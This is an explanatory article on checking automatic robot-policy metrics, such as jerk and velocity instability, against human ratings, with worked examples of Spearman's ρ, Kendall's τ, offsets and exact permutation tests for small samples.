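# Checking Automatic Robot Metrics Against Human Ratings When Samples Are Small

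## Why robot metrics are checked against human ratings

Many robots today use a policy, a trained model that takes in camera images and joint readings and chooses the robot's next action. Researchers test a policy by having the robot try a task many times, such as lifting a can off a table, on real hardware or in a simulator. Each attempt is called a run, or often a "rollout" in papers. At the end of each run, a person or a rule in the simulator decides whether the robot did the task. This decision is the run's success label, and the policy's success rate is the share of runs labeled successful.

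A success rate doesn't show how the robot carried out the task, so researchers have written automatic metrics, which are scores that a program computes from a run or a system's outputs without a human judge. Some measure how smoothly the arm moved, others how directly it moved toward the object or how much probability the model assigned to its chosen action. A metric is useful only if better scores go with better runs. Before relying on one, researchers usually ask people to grade the same runs, then check whether the metric ranks them in the same order as the people do. The check takes a few lines of code, but interpreting the result is harder, especially when there are only ten or twenty graded runs.

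### What a success label leaves out

Even the success label depends on how success is defined. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), a guide to testing policies, points out that success has to be defined for each task and that definitions vary. *RoboGrade* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues, 2026) combined 2,301 recorded runs from 23 sources. Some sources counted a run as a success when the robot reached the goal, others when the run contained no marked anomaly, and others when it passed a threshold on a task-specific score.

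Successful runs also differ a good deal in quality. Navasardyan and colleagues show two successful runs in which a robot installs a cylinder, once cleanly and once after dropping the part and trying again. Across their 23 sources, 38.9% of successful runs contained a harmful event (a collision, a spill or some damage), a retry, or both. Several of the sources are collections of robot failures, so the share may well be lower in ordinary testing, but these differences would still matter unless it were far lower.

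A success rate also doesn't show what a policy did well in failed runs. The 2024 guide describes several policies for making pancakes. One looks worthless when judged by overall success, but like the others, it could grasp the spatulas and flip the pancake. It struggled to pick the pancake up and get it onto the plate. A developer who saw only the success rate would not know which steps to work on.

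The loss can matter more when comparing policies. In *RoboEval*, Wang, Ung and colleagues (2025) ran five types of policy on eight simulated two-armed tasks and recorded many other measurements alongside success. The policy with the highest success rate came out best in only 34 of 104 comparisons on those other measurements. In a box-packing task, the policies π0.5 and ACT had similar success rates, 54% and 48%, but ACT's movements had a quarter of the jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes, high when a motion is shaky) and covered a path 2.7 times shorter. Choosing by success rate would have meant picking the shakier policy. However, measuring jerk doesn't show whether less of it makes a run better.

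### Why people want a metric, and why they check it first

People can watch and grade every run, but this is slow. In *Eval-Actions* (Liu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), ten experts graded each run in an annotated subset of the data from 1 to 10, based on whether the robot finished the task, how smoothly it moved, whether it hit or dropped anything, and how long it took. The full collection holds more than 13,000 runs, so grading all of it this way would take over 130,000 viewings, and the next policy would need another round. A program can score the same runs without a panel, in the same way each time, and some metrics need little enough computation to run while the robot is still working.

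*R2S-Eval* (2026), which proposes an automatic evaluator for robots, says such a tool should agree with human judgements, save human effort, and detect differences between runs that ended the same way. Saving effort is easy, but agreement has to be shown, because every metric starts as a guess about what good work looks like, and the guess can be wrong for a given task. *Shades of Success* (Genua, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) studied a task where a robot pushes a peg into a hole, and found that among the successful runs, people tended to give *lower* ratings to the shorter and smoother ones. The raters cared about whether the robot lined the peg up properly, and a robot that does this carefully may travel further and make more small corrections. The evidence is weak because there were only nine successful runs, but it shows how a sensible-looking metric could mislead.

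Scores that combine several things raise a further problem because someone has to choose the weights. The *RoboGrade* score takes off half a point for minor harm and two points for severe harm. Navasardyan and colleagues tuned these numbers against human feedback, then asked two annotators which run was better in each of 200 pairs. The score matched the annotators' choices 80% of the time. The annotators matched each other 88% of the time, so 88% is a more useful benchmark for the score than 100%.

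Human raters also make mistakes. In the same study, the annotators sometimes overlooked a brief retry or a minor collision that the score had counted. Researchers use human ratings as the standard mostly because nobody has a better one, and they try to make the ratings steadier by using written criteria and averaging over several raters. They check metrics against human ratings in social robot navigation as well as for robot arms. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) explains that people's perceptions of the robot are part of what needs measuring in that field. *Metrics vs Surveys* (Trepella, Martini and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven numerical metrics with the survey answers of 70 people on 24 experiments.

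### Ranking single runs and ranking whole models

Most of these comparisons use Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two orderings of the same items match. It usually comes with a p-value, the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the observed one if the metric and ratings were unrelated. A false negative occurs when the check fails to detect a real correlation.

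The "items" in that definition can be of two kinds. In a run-level check, they are single runs. Genua and colleagues selected five runs for each combination of three policies and seven simulated tasks, 105 in all. Fifteen people rated every run from 1 (failure) to 5 (perfect) without knowing which policy had produced it. The metric under test learns from 30 demonstrations which relative positions of the objects matter at each stage of a task, and lowers the score of a run that deviates from them. Its scores had a correlation of ρ = 0.81 with the average ratings over the 105 runs. The correlation was 0.28 for a general vision-language model that scored videos of the runs on the same criteria as the raters.

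In a system-level check, the items are whole models, each with an average score. In *Rethinking Video Generation Model for the Embodied World*, Deng, Pan and colleagues (2026) built an automatic benchmark for models that generate videos of robots at work from a picture and a written instruction. To check it, they showed thirty participants pairs of clips by different models and asked which was better. A model earned 5 points for a win, 3 for a tie and 1 for a loss. They then compared the ten models' average scores with the benchmark's. Four models had the same rank in both lists, and the other six were three pairs of neighbours in swapped order, which gives ρ = 0.96 (p < 0.001).

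The 0.96 should not be read as a better result than the 0.81, because it is a correlation over only ten items, one for each model, even though the benchmark covers 650 picture-and-instruction cases. Averaging over many clips can also cancel errors on single ones, so a metric could rank models very well and still be poor at telling a good clip from a bad clip by the same model. System-level agreement is the right check for a metric used to publish a leaderboard, while run-level agreement is the right one for a metric used to remove bad runs from a training set or stop a robot that is going wrong.

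Genua and colleagues could not learn much from ranking policies because they had only three, and their metrics disagreed about which was best. ACT came first on path length, jerk and the vision-language model's scores, but last on the metric they were proposing. They therefore looked at single runs instead.

### A study of 908 successful runs

A larger run-level study shows most of the possible outcomes of such a check. In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*, Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested three vision-language-action models, OpenVLA, π0 and SpatialVLA. These models are policies that take camera images and an instruction in ordinary language ("pick up the apple") and output movement commands.

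All the runs took place in a simulator, on four tasks. In "pick up", the robot had to lift the right object at least 2 centimetres for five consecutive frames. In "move near", it had to bring one object within 5 centimetres of another. "Put on" meant stacking one object on another so that it stayed there, and "put in" meant placing an object fully inside a container. Each model attempted 500 scenes per task, each with up to three distracting objects. Of the 6,000 runs, 908 were real successes.

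Two engineers then watched videos of the 908 successful runs and graded each as high, medium or low quality, and a third expert settled disagreements. The criteria depended on the task. For "pick up", a high grade required the robot to go straight to the object and lift it without hesitating or dropping it. One drop or some hesitation meant medium, and repeated drops or a long delay meant low. The grading took 15 days, with at most 160 runs per session. Cohen's kappa for the two engineers was 0.85, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

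The simulator's rule also passed some runs it should have failed, for example when the object was already inside the container at the start. The paper's counts add up to 79 such runs (a recomputed total), in addition to the 908. They matter most for OpenVLA, where they outnumber the real successes by 10 to 9 on "put in" and by 13 to 6 on "put on". The paper calls these runs "false negatives" in the software-testing sense, which is unrelated to missing a correlation.

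The table gives the counts from Valle and colleagues. Its last column shows the correlation between the grades and one of their metrics, trajectory velocity instability.

| Task | Model | Successes out of 500 | High / medium / low | ρ, velocity instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | OpenVLA | 32 | 18 / 9 / 5 | 0.651 |
| Pick up | π0 | 161 | 51 / 26 / 84 | 0.699 |
| Pick up | SpatialVLA | 191 | 132 / 31 / 28 | 0.561 |
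| Move near | OpenVLA | 69 | 7 / 21 / 41 | 0.066 |
| Move near | π0 | 60 | 16 / 9 / 35 | 0.383 |
| Move near | SpatialVLA | 104 | 55 / 17 / 32 | 0.423 |
| Put in | OpenVLA | 9 | 5 / 3 / 1 | 0.394 |
| Put in | π0 | 72 | 25 / 28 / 19 | 0.261 |
| Put in | SpatialVLA | 42 | 24 / 16 / 2 | 0.500 |
| Put on | OpenVLA | 6 | 2 / 2 / 2 | 0.837 |
| Put on | π0 | 93 | 39 / 16 / 38 | 0.597 |
| Put on | SpatialVLA | 69 | 30 / 19 / 20 | 0.304 |

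The grades alone are strong evidence against relying on success rates. Summing the columns (again a recomputation) gives 404 high, 197 medium and 307 low, so about a third of the successful runs were low quality. On "pick up", π0 is close to SpatialVLA in successes (161 to 191) but has far fewer high-quality runs (51 to 132). On "put in", π0 leads in successes (72 to 42), but the two are nearly tied in high-quality runs (25 to 24).

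Valle and colleagues tested thirteen metrics against these grades. Eight concern the model's uncertainty. Four of the eight use the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible outputs, three measure how abruptly its commands change from one step to the next, and one comes from querying the model several times with the same input to see whether the answer changes. The other five concern the quality of the movement itself. Velocity instability is one of these. If $p_t$ is the position of the robot's tool at step $t$, it takes the size of

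$$p_t - 2p_{t-1} + p_{t-2},$$

which is zero while the tool moves at constant velocity and grows whenever it speeds up, brakes or turns. (The values in the table come from a version that includes the tool's orientation as well as its position.)

A run produces one such value per step but has only one grade, so the team averaged the values over the run. This is reasonable, but one hard knock in a long, calm run may barely change the average, even though it could easily keep the run from getting a high grade. A lower value is meant to be better for all thirteen metrics, and the paper reports the correlations so that a positive ρ means that a metric agrees with the graders.

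Valle and colleagues recommend velocity instability, which was the most consistent of the thirteen metrics. They call a correlation above 0.29 moderate and one above 0.49 strong. The metric reaches at least moderate agreement with human ratings in eight of ten combinations of task and model. This count excludes OpenVLA's 9 runs on "put in" and 6 on "put on", from which they draw no conclusions. Some agreement is to be expected, since the grading criteria reward smooth and direct movement and the metric penalises departures from it. A panel with other priorities might have produced different results.

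Other metrics depended far more on the task. For π0, the version of velocity instability that uses the model's commands instead of the tool's path had a correlation with the grades of 0.833 on "pick up" and 0.768 on "put on", but only 0.131 on "move near" and 0.077 on "put in". A metric built on the probability of the model's top choice even changed sign, with a ρ for π0 of 0.602 on "pick up" and −0.657 on "put on". Runs in which the model was more confident tended to get better grades in the first task and worse grades in the second. Both figures come from more than a handful of runs (161 and 93). Anyone who validated this metric on "pick up" alone and then used it to select runs on "put on" would have tended to choose the worse ones. Valle and colleagues advise practitioners to analyse the metrics afresh for their own models.

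For "move near", the team found that agreement was weak partly because none of the metrics measures the object's orientation. The graders marked a run low if the object ended up turned from its original orientation, since an open bottle would spill. When the team excluded those runs, the ρ of velocity instability rose from 0.383 to 0.481 for π0 and from 0.066 to 0.261 for OpenVLA, but only from 0.423 to 0.444 for SpatialVLA. Much of the weak agreement therefore remains unexplained.

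The team also compared successful runs with failed ones. A different metric did best here, one that tracks whether the tool keeps getting closer to its goal. It separated successes from failures in nearly every comparison, but it was an unreliable guide to quality among the successes. For SpatialVLA on "move near", its correlation with the grades was −0.390. The smoothness metrics were weaker at separating successes from failures. In some failed runs the robot never moved, perhaps because the model had not found the object. These runs received excellent smoothness scores because a motionless arm has no instability to measure. Valle and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum amount of movement before the score counts.

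## What Spearman's coefficient measures and what it leaves out

Every ρ that Valle and colleagues report comes from the same short calculation. Rank the runs by the automatic metric, rank them again by human rating, and compute Pearson's correlation between the two columns of ranks. For any two columns of numbers $x$ and $y$ with averages $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$, Pearson's correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}.$$

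A run increases the numerator if it is above average in both columns or below average in both, and decreases it if it is above average in one and below average in the other. Dividing by the denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1.

Ranks make this simpler. When no two runs have the same value, each column contains the whole numbers from 1 to $n$ in some order, so its average and spread depend only on $n$. All that can vary is $d$, the difference between a run's two ranks, and the formula reduces to

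$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Without ties, the shortcut ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)) gives Spearman's coefficient exactly, where n is the number of runs and d is the difference between a run's rank on the metric and its rank in the human ratings. Σd² ranges from 0 when the two orders are identical (ρ = 1) to n(n² − 1)/3 when they are opposite (ρ = −1). When runs share a value, each gets a midrank, the average of the ranks they would occupy, and ρ has to be calculated with the full formula, which is the Pearson correlation of the ranks.

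### Six runs by hand

Suppose a robot attempts a task six times. A program computes the mean jerk of each run, and a panel rates each run from 1 to 10.

| Run | Mean jerk (m/s³) | Average rating | Rank by jerk (1 = lowest) | Rank by rating (1 = best) | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 7.2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| B | 2.4 | 8.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3.1 | 8.1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 3.3 | 5.4 | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
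| E | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 9.6 | 2.3 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 8, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 8)/(6 × 35) = 0.77. Half of the total comes from run A, which was the smoothest but only third in the ratings.

In the table, rank 1 is the best value, meaning the least jerk or the highest rating. Statistical software usually ranks every column from the smallest number upwards, which would give run F rank 6 for jerk and rank 1 for rating, and produce a coefficient of −0.77. To avoid this, researchers can flip the sign of any metric for which lower is better, as Genua and colleagues do with jerk and path length. If a paper doesn't state its convention, a reader can't tell whether −0.77 describes a useful metric or one that gives its best scores to bad runs.

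### Pearson, Kendall and pairwise agreement

Pearson's r measures how close the raw values are to a straight line. With the sign of jerk flipped, the six runs give r = 0.90, higher than ρ, because run F is far from the others on both scales and Pearson's formula weights such runs heavily. On other data, r can be lower than ρ. If six runs had jerks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 and ratings of 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the two orders would match perfectly and ρ would be 1, but r would be only 0.91 because the points lie on a curve. Replacing jerk with its logarithm would raise r to 1 and leave ρ unchanged. This makes ρ convenient for metrics whose units have no natural relation to a rating scale.

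Kendall's τ uses pairs of runs. Six runs make 15 pairs, and in the table jerk and rating put 12 of them in the same order. The exceptions are A–B, A–C and D–E. τ is the number of matching pairs minus the number of mismatched pairs, divided by the total, which here is (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6. Pairwise agreement is the share of matching pairs, here 80%. Viola (2026) points out in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* that, without ties, τ is twice the pairwise agreement minus 1. Guessing at random therefore gives an agreement of about 50% and a τ of about 0.

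The τ of 0.6 and the ρ of 0.77 describe the same six runs, so a τ from one paper is not comparable with a ρ from another. The two coefficients also respond differently to large errors, because ρ squares the rank differences. Suppose a metric swaps the first run with the second, the third with the fourth, and the fifth with the sixth. Three pairs are then in the wrong order, which gives a τ of 0.6 and a ρ of 0.83. If the metric instead moves the fourth-best run to first place and keeps the others in order, three pairs are again in the wrong order and τ is still 0.6, but ρ falls to 0.66.

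Pairwise agreement can be calculated even when people have only said which of two items they prefer. *AQAScore* (2026), which tests metrics for computer-generated audio, reports all three correlations for clips that people rated and the percentage of correctly predicted preferences for clips that they compared in pairs. The 80% match between the *RoboGrade* score and its annotators is also a pairwise figure.

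The choice of coefficient often matters less than it does in these examples. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) computed Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients for many pairs of human evaluations and automatic benchmarks. Pairs with a high value on one coefficient generally had high values on the others.

### The right order at the wrong level

Suppose people rate five runs 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and an automatic judge gives them 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The judge's scores are always two points too high, yet ρ, r and τ are all 1 and pairwise agreement is 100%. The judge is perfect for choosing the better of two runs, but not for a lab that keeps every run scoring 6 or more. The lab would keep two of the five runs using the human ratings and four using the judge's scores.

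*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) used a video-generating model to predict how often eight versions of a policy would succeed on real robots. The predictions ranked the versions accurately and had a strong linear correlation with the real success rates, but they were too low. They were good enough to pick the best version, but not to tell whether a version succeeds 80% of the time.

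The remedy is to report the offset separately. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a study of simulated surgical robots, reports the mean bias error, the average of simulated minus real success rate. For the five runs above, the same calculation gives +2. Another option is an intraclass correlation (ICC) for absolute agreement, a measure of agreement between raters that falls when one scores higher than the rest, but it must be calculated from the scores themselves. *CLPIPS* (Trinh, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of ICC to compare an image-similarity metric with human judgments, but calculates it from ranks of 1 to 10. Any set of ten untied ranks averages 5.5, so the ranks cannot show an offset.

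An offset is more harmful when it differs between tasks. Suppose policy A's real success rates on two tasks are 90% and 50%, and policy B's are 50% and 60%. A simulator predicts 60% and 10% for A, and 50% and 70% for B. It ranks the policies correctly on each task, but its averages are 35% for A and 60% for B, while the real averages are 70% and 55%. Viola gives a similar case with three policies, in which the evaluator orders them correctly on every task but still gives the worst one the highest average.

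### Which runs are out of place

Spearman's ρ summarises the whole ranking, so it can be high even when the metric badly misplaces the most important run. Suppose the worst of twenty runs ends with the robot knocking over a glass. If a metric ranks that run tenth and puts the other nineteen in the right order, ρ is 0.92. If it ranks that run as the best of the twenty, ρ is still 0.71. A lab that wants to screen out dangerous runs should therefore check where the metric ranks them, whatever the value of ρ.

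A high ρ also doesn't guarantee that a metric picks the best model. Deng and colleagues' ρ of 0.96 comes from three swaps of neighbours, and it would be the same wherever in the list those swaps occurred. It would also be the same if the metric instead put the third-best model first and moved the best two down one place each.

The coefficient also doesn't depend on how much better one item was than another. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) raises this limitation about ranking policies in simulation. Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 78% and 30% of the time on a real robot. One simulator swaps the top two and another swaps the bottom two. Both simulators have ρ = 0.5, even though the top two policies differ by 2 percentage points and the bottom two by 48.

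*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) introduced the mean maximum rank violation to separate such cases. For each policy, the metric takes the largest real gap in success rate between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, or zero if there is none. It then averages these values over all policies. The first simulator scores (0.02 + 0.02 + 0)/3 = 0.013 and the second scores (0 + 0.48 + 0.48)/3 = 0.32, where lower is better. The same calculation would work for single runs with human ratings in place of success rates, and the result would be in rating points.

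Viola asks how much a decision could lose if all one knows is the correlation. Researchers test K policies on several tasks, both for real and in a simulator, and use the simulator to pick a policy for each task. The loss is the real success rate they give up compared with the best picks, averaged over tasks. If ρ covers all the results together and there are no ties, the largest possible loss is

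$$K\left(\frac{1-\rho}{4}\right)^{1/3},$$

or 1 if the formula gives more than that. With five policies, a guarantee of losing no more than five percentage points needs a ρ of at least 0.999996. This is a worst case over every simulator with that correlation, including very contrived ones, and typical losses would be far smaller. Still, it means that no ρ a robotics lab is likely to obtain can rule out a bad choice without the underlying results.

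### Another policy, or another explanation

Spearman's ρ describes only the runs used to compute it, so it can differ between models on the same task. In the study by Valle and colleagues, the metric that best separated successes from failures correlated with the grades on "move near" at −0.390 for SpatialVLA, but at 0.386 for OpenVLA and 0.327 for π0. Validating the metric only on OpenVLA and π0 would not have revealed the negative correlation.

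The successful runs of Genua and colleagues also show the dependence on the task that Valle and colleagues found. In those runs, the correlation between low jerk and high ratings was 0.84 for plugging in a charger, −0.06 for poking a cube and −0.55 for inserting a peg, though these figures are rough because they come from only 8, 12 and 9 runs, respectively.

Even a stable correlation may not mean that the metric measures quality. When the robot had to close a drawer, smoother runs got better ratings (ρ = 0.54 over 14 successes), and Genua and colleagues conclude that the raters were judging smoothness. That is plausible, but every run by the policy ACT had less jerk than any run by another policy, Diffusion Policy. If the raters preferred ACT's runs for some other reason, such as how the gripper met the drawer, smoother runs would still have got better ratings.

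Genua and colleagues tested their own metric with an experiment. They took well-planned runs and tilted or rolled the object by 5, 10, 25 or 45 degrees while the robot carried it. (For the drawer, they rotated the gripper.) In all seven tasks, the average score fell as the angle grew. Because they changed only the angle, they could attribute the fall to it, which a correlation with ratings would not have allowed. Raters are still needed to find out whether people mind tilts of that size.

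The same experiment shows how little ρ depends on the size of an effect. The correlation between angle and score was −0.98 for placing a can and −0.97 for closing a drawer, although at 45 degrees the can score had dropped from 0.99 to 0.65 and the drawer score from 1.00 to 0.42.

### How averaging hides a drop

Valle and colleagues take a plain average of instability over a run's time steps, which can hide a single hard knock. Suppose a run of 200 steps has an instability of 1 at every step except three, when the gripper hits the table and the value jumps to 20. Its average is 1.285. A second run has no collision but is slightly unsteady throughout, at 1.3 per step. The metric ranks the run with the collision as better, but most raters would surely disagree.

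One fix is to square the values before averaging and take the square root at the end (the root mean square), which gives large values more weight. The collision run then scores 2.64 and the restless run stays at 1.3. Taking the maximum would separate them further, but the score would then depend on a single reading, which could be faulty.

It isn't clear that this helps much in practice. Valle and colleagues tested two metrics based on the jerk of the tool's position, one a plain average and the other a root mean square. Excluding the two combinations of task and model with fewer than ten runs, the root mean square had a higher correlation with the grades in five cases and a lower one in the other five, and the difference never exceeded about 0.06 (recomputed from their results). The paper also describes averaging every metric's per-step values over the run, which may have reduced the difference.

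The metric proposed by Genua and colleagues has the same weakness because it averages a cost $c$ over the frames of a run. If the run ends in success, its score is $e^{-\bar{c}/2}$. A deviation with a cost of 4 per frame leaves the score at 0.90 if it lasts for 5 frames in 100, but lowers it to 0.37 if it lasts for 50. Weighting by duration is sensible for a peg held at a bad angle, but less so for a collision, which can do all its damage in one frame. A developer can at least plot the cost of each frame to see when something went wrong.

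Some mistakes don't change the robot's motion, so no way of averaging jerk would reveal them. Genua and colleagues describe two examples from successful runs. In one, the gripper dragged a bin along while releasing a ball. In the other, a peg missed its hole and pushed against the box.

### Where "strong" comes from

Valle and colleagues attribute their scale, on which "strong" starts above 0.49, to the psychologist Jacob Cohen. *A Power Primer*, Cohen's 1992 guide to choosing sample sizes, lists correlations of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50 as small, medium and large, but he meant these values for planning studies. Researchers have to guess the size of the true effect before they can work out how many participants they need, and Cohen offered conventional values for those who found guessing difficult. He described a medium effect as one that a careful observer would probably notice with the naked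 eye, and acknowledged that his definitions were subjective. He also defined the values for Pearson's r in a whole population, whereas Valle and colleagues apply them to Spearman's ρ in a sample.

Cohen warned against taking the labels "small", "medium" and "large" too literally. *Size Matters* (2022) quotes his remark that "all conventions are arbitrary", and *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) cites his advice that the labels depend on the field and the research method.

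Other authors use different cutoffs. *Comparing the Pearson and Spearman Correlation Coefficients Across Distributions and Sample Sizes* (2024) calls 0.2 moderate, 0.4 strong and 0.8 very strong. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an old handbook on hiring tests, reprints a scale on which "high" begins at 0.60 or 0.70, then rejects such generalisations about size. The ρ of 0.423 for velocity instability on SpatialVLA's "move near" runs is therefore moderate or strong depending on the scale. Trinh and colleagues had the same problem with ICC. Tuning their metric on human rankings raised its ICC from 0.60 to 0.68. Both values are "moderate" on one published scale, but on another the metric improved from "fair" to "good".

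Basing the labels on data would not solve this. *Correlational Effect Size Benchmarks* collected 147,328 correlations from two journals of applied psychology and divided them into equal thirds. The boundaries fell at between a third and a half of Cohen's values. By that standard, nearly every metric in the robot studies would look impressive. But most of those correlations link different things, such as a personality trait and performance at work, and nobody expects them to be high. A metric and a panel of raters are both supposed to measure the quality of the same run. The nearest comparison in psychology is between two measures of closely related abilities. *Comparing the Pearson and Spearman Correlation Coefficients Across Distributions and Sample Sizes* reports that these correlations can be as high as 0.8.

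A metric with a ρ of 0.49 only just counts as strong. If the metric and the ratings both follow a bell curve and have no ties, that ρ corresponds to a pairwise agreement of about 67%. The metric would therefore put about one pair in three in the wrong order, compared with one in two for random guessing.

Whether a metric can replace raters depends on how well a rater would have done. Genua and colleagues report a reliability of 0.82 for a single rater over all 105 runs, and 0.99 for the average of all fifteen raters. If a rating is the run's true quality plus independent error, a reliability of 0.82 means that one rater's scores would have a correlation of about √0.82 = 0.91 with the average of a very large panel. This recomputed figure is rough because it is closer to a Pearson correlation than to a ρ. Their metric's correlation with the average of the fifteen raters was 0.81, which is at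 or near the top label on every scale above, but one attentive person would probably have matched the panel better.

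## How the significance of a rank correlation is tested

The six runs ranked by hand gave a ρ of 0.77 between low jerk and high ratings. With only six runs, a correlation this strong can arise by chance. A significance test calculates the p-value, which is the probability of getting a correlation at least this strong if jerk and ratings were unrelated.

The calculation starts from the null hypothesis that the metric and the ratings are unrelated. *Spearman correlation coefficient*, a tutorial for the Python library SciPy, explains that under this hypothesis any value of one variable was equally likely to be paired with any value of the other. If jerk is unrelated to the ratings, for example, run A's rating could just as easily have gone to run F.

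Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024), a paper on translation metrics, defines it formally as the condition that, under the null hypothesis, permuting the labels of the observations leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The data don't have to follow a normal distribution, which suits ratings from 1 to 5. But runs that share a task or a policy tend to resemble each other, which can break the assumption.

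### Counting every possible order

If all pairings are equally likely, a program can find the p-value with an exact permutation test. It keeps the metric's ranks fixed and computes ρ for every possible order of the ratings. The p-value is the share of orders whose ρ is at least as far from zero as the observed one.

Four runs have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders, few enough to list. The table shows how many of these orders give each strength of correlation when no two runs are tied.

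| ρ, ignoring the sign | Orders out of 24 | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2 | 0.083 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0.333 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.417 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 0.750 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.917 |
| 0.0 | 2 | 1.000 |

Four runs can be ranked in 24 orders. One of these matches the metric's order exactly and another reverses it, so even perfect agreement has a two-sided p-value of 2/24 = 0.083. With four runs, therefore, no metric can reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

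With five runs there are 120 possible orders, and perfect agreement gives p = 2/120 = 0.017. The next highest value is ρ = 0.9, which occurs when two neighbours in the ranking are swapped. Four orders do this. Together with the perfect order and the reversals of all five, that makes ten, so p = 10/120 = 0.083, which is not significant at the 0.05 level.

For the six runs ranked by jerk, the squared rank differences added up to 8. Of the 720 possible orders, 37 have a sum of 8 or less, and another 37 have a correlation at least as strong in the opposite direction. The two-sided p-value is therefore 74/720 = 0.103. A metric unrelated to the ratings would have a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about one time in ten.

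A researcher who predicted the direction beforehand could count only positive correlations. This one-sided test gives 37/720 = 0.051 for the six runs and 1/24 = 0.042 for perfect agreement on four. People who propose a metric usually do predict a direction, since they expect better runs to get better scores. But in the peg task studied by Genua and colleagues, the smoother runs tended to get lower ratings, which a one-sided test could not detect, so the two-sided test is the safer default. Researchers have to choose the test before they look at the data, because switching to a one-sided test afterwards can halve the p-value without adding any evidence.

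Ten runs have 3.6 million possible orders, which a computer can still go through, but fifteen have 1.3 trillion. CRAN's *Spearman's Rank Correlation Test*, a package for the statistical language R, avoids this enumeration for up to 22 items by including the precomputed exact distribution. For larger samples, a program can shuffle the ratings at random, say 10,000 times, and count how many shuffles give a ρ at least as high as the observed one. At a p-value near 0.05, the typical random error from 10,000 shuffles is only about 0.002.

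### The usual shortcut

Many programs don't count orders at all. They convert ρ to

$$t = \rho\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

and look up the p-value in Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. This works well for large samples. For very small ones, the p-value tends to be too low near the threshold, where it matters most. With five runs and ρ = 0.9, t is 3.58 and the formula gives p = 0.037, while the exact value is 0.083. With four runs in perfect order, the formula divides by zero. The p-value then comes out as 0 instead of 0.083.

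SciPy's standard Spearman function uses the shortcut by default. According to the SciPy documentation, the resulting p-value is accurate only for more than 500 observations, and users with smaller samples should consider a permutation test. The documentation includes code for one, with an example whose six pairs happen to have the same ρ as the six runs above. For that example, the shortcut gives a p-value of 0.072 and the permutation test gives 0.103.

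By contrast, R is set to compute an exact p-value for Spearman's ρ by default, according to the R Project source code. The R Project's *Test for Association/Correlation Between Paired Samples* says the result is exact only for fewer than ten observations. For ten or more, R uses an Edgeworth series, a more refined approximation than the t formula. In the bug report *cor.test(method = spearman, exact = TRUE) not exact*, Simcha (2009) reported that R consequently gave a one-sided p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ for ten items in perfect order, when the true value is 1 in 3.6 million.

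Although that error is large, it doesn't change anyone's conclusion, and neither does the error for the ten video models ranked by Deng and colleagues. Their ρ of 0.96 has an exact p-value of about 0.00005 and a t-formula p-value of about 0.000007 (both recomputed, assuming no ties), and both are far below the p < 0.001 that they report. The error matters more for the five runs with ρ = 0.9, where a lab using SciPy's default would report p = 0.037 and a lab using R's default would report p = 0.083 from the same data.

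### How high ρ has to be

The next table gives the smallest ρ that is significant at the two-sided 5% level when there are no ties. The exact values come from the 0.025 column of the University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman's Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs*, because that table is one-sided. The last column gives the cutoffs recomputed with the t formula.

| Runs | Smallest significant ρ, exact | Cutoff by the t formula |
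|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.878 |
| 6 | 0.886 | 0.811 |
| 7 | 0.786 | 0.754 |
| 8 | 0.738 | 0.707 |
| 9 | 0.700 | 0.666 |
| 10 | 0.648 | 0.632 |
| 11 | 0.618 | 0.602 |
| 12 | 0.587 | 0.576 |
| 13 | 0.560 | 0.553 |
| 14 | 0.538 | 0.532 |
| 15 | 0.521 | 0.514 |

Published tables differ slightly. One from the University of Washington has the same values for 6 to 11 runs, but its values for 12 to 15 runs are up to 0.007 higher. It has no entry for five runs because under its rule ρ must exceed the printed value, which would be 1, the highest value ρ can take.

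A correlation that falls between the two columns, such as a ρ of 0.714 from eight runs, is significant by the t formula but not by the exact test. The gap between the columns shrinks from 0.12 at five runs to 0.007 at fifteen, so SciPy's figure of 500 is very cautious for deciding only whether p is below 0.05. Still, an exact or shuffled test takes only a few lines of code, so there is little reason to use the t formula on a dozen runs.

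The table puts some of the earlier results in perspective. Genua and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between low jerk and high ratings over 8 successful charger runs, which clears the cutoff of 0.738. Their −0.55 for the peg came from 9 runs and falls well short of 0.700. The 0.54 for closing a drawer, over 14 runs, only just passes. (All three comparisons assume untied ratings; ties change the cutoffs.)

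The peg result doesn't show that jerk and ratings are unrelated in that task. SciPy's tutorial says that nobody should use this test as evidence *for* the null hypothesis. With nine runs, a correlation large enough to matter in practice can easily fail to reach significance.
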